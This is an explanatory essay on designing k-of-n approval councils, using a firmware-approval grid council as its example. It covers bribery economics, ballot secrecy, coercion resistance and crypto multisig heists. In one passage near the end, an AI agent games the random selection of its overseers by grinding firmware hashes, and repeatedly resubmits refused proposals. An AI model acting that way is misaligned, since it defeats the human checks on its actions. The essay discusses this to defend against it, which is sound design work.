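FIFA's investigator, Michael Garcia, found that leaders of most, if not all, of the bidding nations had spoken directly with voters, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017). Barack Obama received three voters at the White House. Vladimir Putin met six, according to CFJC Today's *FIFA publishes Garcia report on 2018-2022 World Cup bidding* (2017). These contacts were not bribery, but they show how easily a bidder can lobby the members of a small committee one by one. Garcia blamed flaws in the process on a "culture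 of expectation and entitlement" among the voters, according to RNZ's *Fifa corruption report to be released* (2017).

Claims that bribes bought votes are allegations. Garcia found "no evidence" that Russia's bid team or Putin had unduly influenced voters, although the Russian bid gave the investigation only limited cooperation. The New York Times concluded that Garcia had no hard evidence of bribery by either winning bid, as quoted in Play the Game's *Garcia's FIFA report released*. In an indictment made public in April 2020, American prosecutors alleged that FIFA officials had taken or been offered bribes for their votes (UPI, 2020). They alleged that Rafael Salguero, a former president of Guatemala's football federation, was promised $1 million for supporting Russia. Salguero had already pleaded guilty to fraud and money laundering (Sport Resolutions, *US Prosecutors allege FIFA members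 took bribes for Qatar World Cup votes*), but that plea does not prove the claim about his vote. Qatar and Russia deny the allegations (CNN, *Qatar and Russia deny allegations of bribery surrounding World Cup bids*).

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sixteen Additional FIFA Officials Indicted for Racketeering Conspiracy and Corruption* announced eight guilty pleas in the wider FIFA investigation, but these do not establish that anyone sold a vote in 2010. That ballot was secret, so if the prosecutors are right about the bribery, secrecy did not prevent it.

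### How nine votes could cost $900

Dal Bó (2007) showed in *Bribing Voters* that buying a whole committee can cost almost nothing if the briber can see how each member voted.

Suppose a supplier wants the grid council to approve flawed firmware, and each member would give up $100,000 to prevent that. Paying six members enough to vote yes would cost a little over $600,000. But the supplier could instead privately offer each of the nine members $100 for a yes vote, plus another $100,000 if that vote is decisive. Under the six-of-nine rule, a yes vote is decisive when exactly five of the other eight members also vote yes. The table shows how one member fares, counting the harm from the firmware as a $100,000 loss.

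| How many of the other eight approve | This member refuses | This member approves |
|---|---|---|
| Four or fewer; the firmware fails either way | $0 | +$100 |
| Exactly five; this vote decides | $0 | +$100 |
| Six or more; the firmware passes either way | −$100,000 | −$99,900 |

Approving leaves the member $100 better off in every row, so all nine approve. No single vote is then decisive, because the firmware would also pass with eight approvals. The supplier keeps every promise and pays $900 in total, and each member ends up $99,900 worse off than if they had all refused.

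Even if the members foresee this and agree to refuse, each still gains $100 by breaking the agreement, unless they can enforce it. Bribing a single engineer with the same preferences would cost the supplier $100,000, so in this case the council is far cheaper to corrupt than the one approver it replaced.

Raising the threshold to seven or eight doesn't change the price, because nine approvals still leave at least one to spare. Only a unanimity rule makes every vote decisive, which raises the price to about $900,000 but also gives every member a veto.

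Dal Bó was describing a worst case, in which members believe that the supplier will pay and care only about the result of the vote. The belief is more plausible if the supplier is a company that deals with many committees over many years. If each member would need $20,000 to accept the guilt or later blame of voting for bad firmware, whatever the result, the supplier has to pay that much to at least seven members, one more than the threshold. The total is then about $140,000.

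### Simpler bribes, and hidden votes

A real briber might struggle to explain an offer that depends on eight other people's votes. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) studies a flat payment for each yes vote. In its model, each member privately knows how much the proposal would harm them, and the briber wants to be certain that it passes.

Suppose a committee has three members and needs two votes to approve an action, and the harm each member would suffer from approval is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Buying two members costs 2, because each payment has to cover the worst possible harm, which is 1. Buying all three costs less in total, because each vote is then less likely to decide the outcome.

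To see why, suppose members accept the payment only if their harm is below some cutoff v. Each of the other two then approves with probability v, so the chance that exactly one of them does is 2v(1 − v). Only in that case does a yes vote cause the harm. A member right at the cutoff therefore expects a yes vote to cost them

v × 2v(1 − v) = 2v²(1 − v)

This is highest when v is 2/3, at 8/27. If the briber offers each member slightly more than 8/27, no cutoff leaves a member indifferent between accepting and refusing, so all three accept. The bribes total slightly more than 8/9, less than half the price of buying two members.

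Louis-Sidois and Musolff show that when harm is distributed in this way, the cheapest plan is always to pay every member. The table applies their formula to the council of nine, with harms anywhere up to $100,000. The last column covers a secret vote, where the briber sees only the result and cannot reward individual votes. The briber then has to promise $100,000 each to as many members as the threshold requires, payable if the action passes.

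| Threshold, out of nine | Votes visible, extra payment for a decisive vote | Votes visible, flat payment for each yes vote | Votes hidden, payment only if the action passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $900 | $130,000 | $500,000 |
| 6 | $900 | $164,000 | $600,000 |
| 7 | $900 | $214,000 | $700,000 |
| 8 | $900 | $312,000 | $800,000 |
| 9 | $900,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 |

With flat payments, a higher threshold raises the price of buying a decision, but bribing six of nine members still costs much less than six times the price of bribing one engineer. Hiding the votes helps more than raising the threshold by one or two votes.

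The same reasoning explains why a briber might exaggerate his support. If members believe that the action will pass without them, a small favour is enough to win their votes. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, an earlier version of the paper, discusses the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who was convicted of jury tampering in 1964. Testimony in the case suggested that Hoffa tried to convince jurors he had already bought the others.

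Members who would refuse any bribe can sharply raise the price of buying a vote. Suppose two of the nine are incorruptible and spot the flaw. The supplier can pay the other seven $100 each, or $700 in total, because none of them is decisive. With three incorruptible members, the remaining six are all decisive and cost about $600,000. With four, the supplier cannot get six votes at any price. Dal Bó notes that a higher threshold can therefore protect a committee that has enough incorruptible members, though it does little for one whose members can all be bribed.

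But incorruptible members can still make mistakes. If each of three such members approves 20% of bad actions, 49% of bad actions will get at least one of their votes. The supplier then has a vote to spare and pays only $600.

Dal Bó also considers letting members decide by secret ballot, before each vote, whether to require unanimity for that proposal. Unanimity would make every member decisive, so the cheap offers would no longer work. If all nine had to agree to the change, the supplier could prevent it by fully compensating one member, for $100,000. If any one member could demand it, the supplier would have to compensate all nine, but each member would again have a veto.

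### When is it better for votes to be public?

Secret voting also prevents people with a good reason to watch members from seeing how they vote. In Dal Bó's model, public voting is better if members lose a great deal when they are seen to vote badly and observers can tell a bad vote from a good one. A briber then has to compensate members for that loss, and the electorate can remove corrupt members while keeping honest ones. Secrecy is better if observers are badly informed or have interests of their own.

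Dal Bó uses this to explain why the European Central Bank kept its members' votes secret while the Bank of England published them. The European bank's members came from different countries, and each country might press its own member to favour it. The grid council resembles the European bank if its members come from the company, the regulator and a university. Their employers would watch every vote, but the public could not judge a firmware approval until the relays failed.

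Partial secrecy may be worse than none. If a briber has a spy who can see the votes, the cheap offers work again, while nobody else can check how the members voted.

### What happened when skating judges became anonymous

The International Skating Union (ISU) tried secrecy after result-fixing in ice dance came to light at the 2002 Winter Olympics. The names of the nine judges remained public, but the ISU no longer revealed which judge gave which mark, as the World DanceSport Federation's *Adjudicators Anonymous* explains. The public saw only an average that left out the highest and lowest marks. The ISU wanted to protect judges from outside pressure, and it still reviewed their individual marks internally.

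*Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (Zitzewitz, 2014) examined favouritism after skating judges' marks became anonymous. Outsiders could no longer measure one judge's bias directly, but they still knew who was on each panel. The paper therefore measured how much better skaters scored when a judge from their own country was on the panel. This advantage, which includes both the judge's own favouritism and any deals with other judges, rose slightly after the change.

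The ISU changed its scoring system at the same time, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of secrecy. The result is still easy to understand, because a judge who sincerely prefers a compatriot needs no bribe, and hiding the marks removes the embarrassment of showing that preference. Secrecy also did not change who chose the judges. Zitzewitz had earlier found that biased judges were more likely than others to be chosen for the Olympics in figure skating, where national federations picked them, but less likely in ski jumping, where selection was centralized. The skating journalist Bev Smith argued that anonymity would not stop federations from pressuring their own judges.

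Anonymity also made accusations hard to settle. After a disputed result at the 2014 Games, the ISU's assessors reported that one Russian judge's marks were within the acceptable range, but outsiders could not see that judge's marks to check the finding. The ISU ended anonymity two years later, according to Eurosport's *Despite reforms, figure skating battles scoring flaws*.

At the 2026 Games, anyone could see which judge had given which mark. AP reported that the French judge had put the French ice dancers nearly eight points ahead of the Americans in the free dance, and that the Americans would have won gold without that judge's marks. The ISU expressed full confidence in the scores. Five of the nine judges had favoured the Americans, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Chock and Bates say their near-perfect skate felt like a win* (2026). Publishing the marks let people argue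 about specific scores, but it did not prevent the dispute or show whether the judge was biased. The case also illustrates an advantage of counting votes instead of averaging scores, since a council member with an extreme opinion still adds only one vote.

### What else a secret vote hides

If the grid council keeps no record of individual votes and firmware it approved then damages the relays, investigators can't find out who voted for it. They may need to know which members were bribed, whose key a thief used, and who approved the file without opening it. Carelessness may well be the most common of these problems, and members who know nobody can trace their votes have less reason to read carefully.

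Capture would be even harder to find. A single vote cannot reveal a pattern, but comparing a member's fifty votes for a supplier's products with the votes of colleagues who read the same files might. Pham-Kanter could look for such patterns at the FDA only because each member's votes were on record.

### Voting under threat

Members who can prove how they voted can sell their votes more easily and are also easier to coerce. Letting members choose whether to keep their ballots secret prevents neither problem, because a briber or coercer will ask for proof.

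*Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2005) requires that a coercer be unable to tell whether a voter obeyed, even if the coercer demanded the voter's secret keys or ordered the voter to stay away.

In their scheme, each voter privately receives a secret code, called a credential, and sends it in encrypted form with the ballot. A voter under threat makes up a false credential and either hands it over or votes with it while the coercer watches. The system accepts the ballot and appears to treat it like any other. The voter later casts the real ballot in private. Before counting, several officials shuffle the encrypted ballots, compare the hidden credentials with the official list without revealing them, and discard any that don't match. Nobody can trace a discarded ballot back to its sender.

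The voter needs a moment of privacy when receiving the credential and another when casting the real vote. A coercer who holds a grid engineer captive until the vote closes would prevent the engineer from casting that real vote in private. The scheme also requires that the coercer has not corrupted too many of the officials.

In a council of nine, the vote count can reveal individual votes, which seldom happens in a national election. A result of nine to zero shows how everyone voted. The council should therefore announce only whether the action passed. Even then, if a coercer has threatened six members and the firmware is rejected, the coercer knows that at least one of them disobeyed and may punish all six. The number of discarded ballots could also expose a member, although software could hide that number by adding dummy ballots to every vote.

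### Silent alarms

A duress signal is a simpler defence. Each member has a normal PIN and a second one to use under threat. Both PINs produce the same screen and thank-you message, but when a member enters the second one, the system does not count the approval and alerts security staff.

The designer has to decide how the alarm affects the vote. If it only removes one approval, the action can still pass with six others, some of which may also be coerced. If it stops the action, any compromised member can block a good proposal by pretending to be under threat, whereas the six-of-nine rule otherwise lets the council withstand three obstructive members. A reasonable compromise is for one alarm to pause the action for a few hours while someone checks that the member is safe.

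A coercer who knows about the second PIN may demand both PINs, or wait to see whether the relays change. A standard delay between approval and action would help against a coercer who waits. If approved firmware always goes out at least two days later, the coercer at first learns nothing from seeing no change, and the police have time to reach the member. The delay has to apply to every approval, because one that followed only duress signals would reveal them. An urgent request to isolate a substation could not wait that long, so duress signals would protect members less in an emergency.

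### Signed approvals are receipts

All of this conflicts with EP-QUORUM's signed approvals, from which a briber can learn whom to pay as easily as an investigator can learn whom to question. A coercer can also use the protocol's signed refusals to see who disobeyed.

A duress signal is also hard to combine with signatures that anyone can check. If the signature made with the second PIN fails the public check, the coercer can see the failure. If it passes, the system that controls the relays will count it unless an instruction to ignore it arrives over a separate private channel. The company would then have to protect that channel as carefully as the signatures.

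*Designated Verifier Proofs and Their Applications* (Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo, 1996) describes a partial solution, a proof that convinces only one chosen recipient because that recipient could have made an identical one. The system that controls the relays could accept such a proof as a member's approval because the system had not forged it itself. A briber who saw the same approval could not tell whether it was genuine, but neither could a court, so the company would lose the evidence it wanted signatures to provide.

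### Records that stay sealed until a review

The company could keep each vote secret from colleagues, employers and the public, but store an encrypted record of it. An isolated counting system would announce only whether the action had passed. The company would split the decryption key among three outside trustees, such as an auditor, an official at the regulator and a retired judge, so that any two could open a record together.

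| Arrangement | Can a briber confirm how a member voted? | Can an investigator find out who approved? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed approvals that anyone can check | Yes | Yes |
| Secret vote with no record | Only when the result gives it away | No |
| Secret vote with a sealed record | Only with help from two trustees, or through a technical flaw | Yes, if two trustees agree |

One such flaw, which is easy to overlook, comes from the random number that encryption mixes into each vote. A member who keeps that number can later prove to a briber what the sealed record contains, so the counting system should add more randomness that members never see. The hashes that can protect members' written judgments before a discussion have the same weakness, because each member knows the random number behind their own hash. A member can use it to prove only their first judgment, which may differ from their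 final vote, but a briber might pay for that proof too.

The rules for opening records matter as much as the encryption. If trustees open them only after a disaster, careless members may go unnoticed for years. Trustees could catch them sooner by opening every vote on test proposals, because the right answer is known and no real action depends on it. Members cannot tell a good test from a real proposal, so they have to read both carefully. For real proposals, the trustees could open the records after serious harm, and also open a small random sample. If they open one vote in twenty, a member who sells ten votes has a 40% chance of having at least one opened.

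An opened vote shows that a member approved bad firmware, but not why. The trustees would need to compare it with that member's other votes and with how colleagues judged the same file. They should also keep routine findings confidential, because a briber could otherwise promise to pay once the records became public.

The trustees are now targets because a briber who wins over two of them can read every sealed vote. The briber can then go back to making $100 offers while the members still believe their votes are secret.

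## What happened when groups of key holders were attacked?

The fullest public record of determined attacks on k-of-n approval comes from cryptocurrency. This is digital money recorded on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers. Anyone with the right private key can spend the money, and no bank can reverse the payment, so owners of large funds often use a multi-signature account. On the Ethereum blockchain, this is typically a program that pays out only when enough signers approve (Curvegrid, 2025). Each signer controls a separate private key.

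Such an account resembles the grid council in that software enforces the threshold and nobody can undo an approved action. But its signers usually have an easier job, because they only have to confirm that a payment is the one their colleagues planned, whereas the grid council has to judge whether the firmware is safe. In some accounts the signers are computers that approve requests automatically. So thefts from either kind of account show how outsiders obtain enough approvals, but provide little evidence of how often honest members misjudge a proposal.

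### Ronin: five keys and one break-in

Ronin is a blockchain built for the online game Axie Infinity. In 2022, it held users' deposits in an account called a bridge, which paid out when five of nine validators (computers that check and sign transactions) signed. On 23 March, an attacker used five valid signatures to take 173,600 ether (Ethereum's currency) and 25.5 million digital dollars, according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022). Blockworks' *Sky Mavis’ Ronin Network Bridge Exploited for Over $625M* put the total value at roughly $625 million.

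Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine validators, and a separate organisation, the Axie DAO, ran another. In November 2021, when Ronin was struggling with heavy traffic, the Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended a month later, but nobody revoked the permission. The attacker compromised one Sky Mavis employee and got from there into the company's systems, gaining access to its four validators and, through the old permission, to the fifth signature. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, a hacking organisation based in North Korea, according to Ronin's *Back to Building*.

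The rule required five approvals, but an attacker got all five by breaking into one company. The rule assumed separate control, meaning that different people controlled different keys, which was already false before the break-in.

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into any one key holder in a given year, and that the break-ins are independent. With nine separate holders, the attacker has about a 0.09% chance of getting five or more keys that year. If one company can use five of the keys, the chance is 10%, more than a hundred times as high. Revoking the old permission would have lowered it only to about 4%, because the attacker could still combine the company's four keys with any one of the other five.

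Ronin blamed the attack on its small number of validators. That seems only partly right, since 21 validators are no safer under a majority rule if one company controls eleven of them. Ronin did replace all the former Sky Mavis validators. It also increased the total from nine to eleven, and aimed for 21 within three months and eventually more than 100.

Sky Mavis also raised the threshold from five to eight. It had originally chosen five because some validators kept falling behind the others, so a higher threshold could have delayed honest payments. With the 10% figure above, an eight-of-nine rule would have cut the yearly risk to about 0.04% even with the old permission in place. But if each validator works 90% of the time, independently of the others, at least eight of the nine will be working only 77% of the time, compared with 99.9% for at least five.

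The grid company could repeat Ronin's mistake without noticing. If one administrator can reset the passwords and enrol new devices for six members, that administrator can approve the firmware alone, even though the roster lists the six as separate approvers. A similar weakness arises when a member lets a deputy sign during a holiday and forgets to cancel the arrangement, because the deputy can still sign afterwards.

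### Bybit: genuine signers and a false screen

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the Dubai-based cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI held North Korea responsible, according to Reuters' *FBI says North Korea was responsible for $1.5 billion ByBit hack* (2025).

At least three signers had to approve any payment from the account, according to the security firm NCC Group. Their screens showed a routine internal transfer, but the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the account. CertiK, another security firm, reports that Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last and said afterwards that the transaction had been disguised from all the signers.

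Investigators at Sygnia traced the Bybit theft to Safe, which supplied the signing software, and found no compromise of Bybit's own systems, DL News reported. Their findings, quoted in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*, pointed to a single Safe developer's computer. Someone had tricked that developer earlier in the month, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) had suggested instead that the attackers had compromised several signers' devices, which would have meant several separate failures.

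One compromised computer at a supplier was therefore enough to mislead every signer. The signers were loyal and kept control of their keys, but they were misinformed about what they were signing. A higher threshold would not have helped, because the additional signers would have seen the same false screen. EP-QUORUM's check that every signature belongs to the exact action would not have caught the fraud either, because the signatures did belong to the action that went through, even though the screen had described a different one.

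The signers had another chance to notice, but they approved without verifying the full details on the separate hardware devices they signed with, according to Communications of the ACM. The security firm BlockSec points to similar thefts in 2024 from Radiant and the Indian exchange WazirX, so the industry had some warning. After the Bybit theft, Safe rebuilt its infrastructure and replaced all its credentials.

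Bybit's loss was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record until October 2026, when thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied it, according to *North Korea Denies Role in $6.3 Billion Binance Hack* (Mboizi, 2026). The Binance theft was much larger but is less relevant to councils. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) explains that exchanges keep some money in accounts that pay out without human approval, and that Binance's own systems signed the attacker's transactions.

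### Drift: approvals collected in advance

The Security Council of Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, was closer to an approval council. Any two of its five members could change the platform's rules or hand over its administrative powers, with immediate effect. On 1 April 2026, an attacker used two valid approvals to take those powers, then withdrew most of the stolen money in about twelve minutes. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) put the loss at $285 million, and Drift (2026) later counted $295 million. In a June update, Drift (2026) said the forensic firm Mandiant had attributed the theft to a North Korean group it calls UNC6862.

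BlockSec concluded that the attacker had misled two members into approving the takeover in advance. The attacker did not steal their keys. A signed transaction on Solana normally expires after about 90 seconds, but the ones the members signed used a durable nonce, a feature that kept them valid indefinitely. The members could not withdraw their approvals by themselves.

The attacker had two approvals by 23 March. Four days later, Drift moved to a new council because a member was changing, and the move happened to cancel both approvals. By 30 March, the attacker had apparently collected two more. BlockSec suggests that the changeover may have helped the attacker, because members expect unusual signing requests then. The changeover also removed a delay before execution that had typically lasted 24 to 72 hours, according to the security company Range.

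The rule required two members to sign, so the attacker needed two members to make a mistake. If the same misleading request fooled both, one deception was enough. The rule depended on members understanding what they signed. These members signed voluntarily, but they did not know what they were approving or when it would take effect.

A two-of-five rule can approve a good action with three members missing, but it also lets two compromised members approve a bad one. That is a strange balance for powers that can empty the whole platform. A three-of-five rule would have withstood two missing members or two compromised ones. It might not have stopped this attacker, who obtained two approvals twice in a few weeks and never had to seek a third.

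At both Bybit and Drift, the signers unknowingly approved a change in who controlled the money, which made every later payment easy. The grid council could make a similar change by voting to alter its roster, lower its threshold or replace the key that the relays accept. Such a vote needs at least as much protection as a vote on firmware, even though it may look like routine administration.

### Which safeguards would have helped?

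Most of the operators' later changes gave keys to unrelated parties, gave signers an independent way to see the action they were approving, or delayed actions after approval. None of these changes alone would have stopped all three thefts.

| Safeguard | Ronin | Bybit | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more approval required | The attacker would have needed a key from another organisation | Little help; another signer would have seen the same false screen | The attacker would have had to mislead a third member |
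| Keys held by unrelated parties | Very helpful; one break-in would have given one key | Little help if they all used the same signing software | Some help if outsiders were harder to mislead |
| Independent display of the action | No help; the attacker could produce the signatures | Very helpful if the signers had used it | Probably helpful, since the members misunderstood what they were signing |
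| Delay before execution | Helpful only with better monitoring | Helpful if someone had noticed the change of control | Very helpful; the money left within minutes of the takeover |

Drift announced that it would recruit signers from its own contributors and from established organisations in several parts of the Solana industry. It also planned to reveal signers' identities only to people who needed to know them, which would make it harder for an attacker to choose whom to deceive.

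### An independent display of the action

An independent display shows what an action will do, based on the action itself, using software that does not rely on the program requesting the signature. Drift's new rules require each signer to sign on a device used for nothing else, and to check a transaction's content outside the main signing interface before approving it.

For the grid council, each member's device could read the firmware file, compute its hash and show whether the file matches the version the laboratory tested. The device should also list the relays the command would reach and anything else it would change, such as the council's own keys. Hashes are too long for people to compare reliably, so the software should compare them and show the result in plain words.

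The company should avoid buying all nine displays from one supplier. Suppose three suppliers each supply displays to three members. An attacker who breaks into one supplier can mislead only three members, and the other six see the real action. Breaking into two suppliers would mislead six members, enough to approve the action, so the smallest number of upstream faults that can defeat the council rises from one to two. This holds only if the suppliers share no software or data.

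Members also have to read the independent display. Bybit's signers had separate devices but did not check the full details on them. The software could require a member to type something that appears only on that display, such as the number of relays affected. This would prove the member had looked, though a tired member could copy the number without thinking.

An independent display helps members approve the action they intended, but it cannot reveal a firmware flaw that the laboratory missed when it tested the same file.

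### A delay before execution

A delay makes an approved action wait for a fixed time before it takes effect. Drift calls this a "mandatory review window" for detection and intervention. The window is useful only if somebody is watching and can stop the action.

Ronin shows why monitoring matters. Nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether. Sky Mavis admitted that it had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals, and said the new bridge would require human involvement for any withdrawal of that size. A two-day delay would have achieved little if nobody had looked at the waiting transactions.

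The power to stop an action matters just as much. Suppose an attacker misleads six members of the grid council into approving bad firmware, and each of the other three independently has an 80% chance of noticing during the delay. They will halt the installation only 51% of the time if all three must agree, but at least one will pause it 99% of the time if any member can do so alone. That rule would also let a single obstructive member pause every good action, so the company might allow each member one pause of a few hours per proposal and require three members to extend it. The six who approved should also receive an alert that describes the real action, because they may realise it is not what they meant to approve.

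The delay starts once enough members have signed. Approvals still need to expire, so that an attacker can't save them for later, as one did at Drift. Members should also be able to withdraw an approval during the wait, and when the wait ends, the system should check that the facts they relied on still hold.

In November, Solana's developers proposed removing durable nonces, with deactivation planned for 2027 (Brooks, 2026, *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit*). Exchanges and other firms that look after customers' money would have to rethink how they sign transactions offline, so stricter expiry would also burden honest users.

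Delays can still help after an attacker has taken the money. Two of the Drift attacker's transfers went through a service called Wormhole, which held them until late July. They were worth about $5 million on the day of the theft, less than 2% of the total stolen. A delay at Drift could have protected far more of the money.

A delay gives little protection if it can be removed quickly. At Drift, a planned change of council removed the delay a few days before the theft. If the grid company votes to shorten its delay, the change should take effect only after the full existing delay has passed. The company would also need a separate route for urgent requests, such as isolating a substation. Attackers would try to make their requests look urgent, so that route should cover only a short list of actions that operators can reverse, which excludes firmware changes.

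### Attacks that a threshold stopped

A $600 million theft makes the news, but an attack that obtains only four of the five keys it needs may never be made public. These cases therefore show how threshold rules fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

Counting only the thefts can make a good safeguard look bad. Suppose thieves attack 1,000 accounts that need several signatures and succeed against ten, and attack 100 accounts that need only one and succeed against fifty. The multi-signature accounts would have withstood 99% of attacks, compared with 50% for the single-signature accounts. But if the owners of the largest funds prefer multi-signature accounts, those ten thefts could easily be the biggest of the year, which would make multi-signature accounts look more dangerous.

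The successful thefts do provide some evidence about failed attempts. Sky Mavis said its employees were under constant attack from targeted fraudulent messages, and reported only one compromised employee. If the company had revoked the Axie DAO's permission in December 2021, the attacker might have obtained only four of the nine keys. At Drift, the change of council cancelled a set of approvals that the attacker had already collected. If the attacker had given up then, even the members who had signed might never have learned of the attempt.

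Companies with approval councils could reduce this gap by reporting near misses, such as a stolen key that nobody managed to use or a misleading request that members refused. Drift's recovery plan includes quarterly security sessions and a culture of reporting incidents. Its members would have had good reason to report an odd signing request, but they could do so only if they noticed it.

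## How should members be chosen, separated and replaced?

The attacker at Ronin needed only one break-in because one company could use five of the nine keys. To avoid this, a council's members should differ in at least five ways: who employs them, who appointed them, where they get their information, what equipment they use, and which country's laws bind them.

An employer can put pressure on all its staff at once, and an appointing authority has similar power over people it doesn't employ. L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026) describes the council of Scroll, a blockchain network whose upgrades needed approval from nine of the council's twelve members. L2BEAT, a research group that rates such networks and knows several councils at first hand, considered the members independent and highly technical. But the Scroll team had selected them, and it later decided on its own to remove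 the whole council.

The same misleading briefing, or a screen showing false information, can deceive council members even if they have different employers and appointers. A court or government can also give orders to every member in its territory. ENS, a naming service for the Ethereum blockchain, considered members' jurisdictions when it filled the last three of its council's eight seats.

### Which members does each cause reach?

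A company can check a proposed council by extending He and Yu's list of faulty sources to include every person, organisation, document or device that could mislead several members. For each source, the company marks which members it could mislead. It makes sure that no source could mislead six members, which is enough to approve an action. It should also look for any source that could mislead four, which is enough to block one.

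Suppose the grid company fills five of the nine seats, the regulator fills two and a university fills two. The company's chief executive chose the company's five members and both academics. A briefing office writes the only summary anyone reads, and one supplier provides all the signing devices. The table compares this council with a repaired version in which the company, the regulator and a foreign university each appoint three members.

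| Shared cause | Members reached, original council | Members reached, repaired council |
|---|---|---|
| Largest employer | 5 | 3 |
| Most powerful appointing authority | 7 | 3 |
| Most widely used source of evidence | 9 | 3 |
| Largest supplier of signing devices | 9 | 3 |
| Government of the grid's own country | 9 | 5 |

In the original council, every cause except the employer can produce a wrong approval alone, and the employer is only one vote short. If the employer controls its five members and each of the other four independently approves 20% of bad actions, a bad action will get the sixth vote it needs 59% of the time. With three members per employer, at least three of the other six would have to approve the same bad action, which happens about 10% of the time.

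The number of members within the government's reach is the hardest to reduce. It falls to five in the repaired council only because one of the company's members also lives abroad. Those five can still block an action, but the government could probably stop the company from installing firmware even without them.

It also matters how the groups overlap. In this arrangement, each of the nine inner cells is one member, who starts with the evidence at the top of the column and signs on a device from the supplier named in the cell:

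| Employer | Laboratory's relay tests | Operator's fault logs | Supplier's design files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid company | Device supplier X | Device supplier Y | Device supplier Z |
| Regulator | Device supplier Y | Device supplier Z | Device supplier X |
| University | Device supplier Z | Device supplier X | Device supplier Y |

Any two causes of different kinds, such as an employer and a source of evidence, have one member in common here, so together they reach five members, one too few to approve. Two causes of the same kind, such as two employers, share no members and reach six. The three employers, three sources and three device suppliers form 36 pairs, of which nine can defeat the council. If members with the same employer also shared a source and a supplier, 27 pairs could.

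Members still have to share their findings before they vote, since a flaw may show up in only one of the three sources.

He and Yu prove a shortcut that is useful for larger councils. If no cause reaches more than r members, an approval with a threshold of k needs at least k/r causes, rounded up. With a threshold of six and no cause reaching more than two members, at least three causes would have to fail.

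The list can still miss hidden connections. *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations*, a forum post about the council of a blockchain network, warns that checking members' identities cannot show whether they act for somebody else. He and Yu recommend treating a connection as shared whenever nobody knows whether it is. They also recommend checking for shared connections when choosing the members and again after the vote, using records of the evidence each member consulted. The second check could reveal, for example, that a member assigned to the fault logs ran out of time and read the laboratory's report instead.

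### Choosing members by lot

An adversary who knows the nine members can target them. Random selection prevents this by drawing each council from a larger pool. In *Algorand*, Chen and Micali (2016) describe a digital payment system that randomly picks small committees from all its users, and they note that Athens, Florence and Venice once chose officials by lot.

Suppose the grid company has a pool of 60 qualified people, of whom an adversary has compromised 12. The chance that a random council of nine contains exactly j of them is

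C(12, j) × C(48, 9 − j) / C(60, 9)

The first factor counts the ways to choose j compromised people, the second counts the ways to fill the remaining seats with honest ones, and the denominator counts all possible councils. Adding the results for j = 6 to 9 gives a 0.11% chance that the adversary has enough votes to approve an action. The chance of four or more compromised members, enough to block an action, is 6.9%. If the same nine people always served, an adversary able to compromise twelve people could take over six of them.

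The 0.11% figure leaves out mistakes by honest members. If honest members independently approve 20% of bad actions and 90% of good ones, the random council approves about 5.5% of bad actions and 78% of good ones. That is worse than a fixed council with exactly two compromised members, because a quarter of the draws contain three or more. Choosing by lot only stops the adversary from choosing where compromised people sit, and doesn't reduce their share of the pool.

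The 6.9% risk matters most when a council has to act to prevent harm. L2BEAT's *Stages update* describes a possible attack on the network Optimism. Ten of thirteen council members had to agree to reverse a false record of users' funds, so Optimism's foundation could have bribed four members to do nothing for a week and then taken the money. Requiring all thirteen votes would have made the attack easier, since one bribe would have been enough.

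A fresh draw can solve much of the blocking problem. Abera, Gunn and colleagues (2019), in *SADAN*, designed a system in which a random jury of devices, such as networked cars, decides whether another device has been hacked. If the jurors can't reach agreement, the network draws new ones. The grid company could likewise require six votes for a final refusal as well as for an approval, and draw a new council whenever neither side gets six. If honest members never erred, the adversary would eventually get its way with probability

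P(6 or more) / (P(6 or more) + P(3 or fewer))

where each P is the chance of drawing that many compromised members. This is about 0.12%, so the adversary could hardly ever block a good action for long. But honest members do err, and every new council is another chance to approve a bad action. With the error rates above, and each new council judging independently, redrawing raises the share of good actions approved from 78% to 98%, and the share of bad ones from 5.5% to 8.6%. For irreversible firmware the company may prefer to treat a divided vote as a refusal.

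### Why the draw must come after the proposal

If everyone knows who will sit on next month's council, an attacker can hold back the flawed firmware until a council with enough compromised members comes up. The company should therefore finalize the exact proposal before drawing the members.

Nobody should be able to predict or influence the draw, either. Chen and Micali point out that if the contents of the last payment record determined the next committee, an adversary could change one payment to get a better result. The grid company would make this mistake if it used the firmware's hash to pick the council. The AI agent could change an irrelevant comment in the code, compute the new draw and repeat until it found a council with six compromised members. This would take about 875 attempts on average, which a computer might finish in less than a second. A public lottery held after the company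 has fixed the proposal would be a safer source of random numbers.

Submitting a proposal repeatedly gives an attacker more chances to draw a compromised council. With a hundred submissions, the chance of drawing at least one council with six compromised members is about 11%. Abera and colleagues discourage a equivalent tactic, repeated false accusations, by having the jury investigate any device whose accusation fails. The grid company could limit how often a refused proposal can be resubmitted, and could investigate an agent that keeps resubmitting it.

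In Algorand, members learn privately that they have been chosen and reveal it only when they send their message. Corrupting them at that point is useless, and a different committee takes over for the next step. *Formal Modeling and Verification of the Algorand Consensus Protocol in CADP* (2025) explains that an adversary who can't identify members in advance can't target them. People who need two days to study firmware and discuss it can't stay hidden as easily. Abera and colleagues assume that nobody can compromise another juror while a case is in progress. That assumption is reasonable for a process that takes seconds, but much less so for a council that meets over several days.

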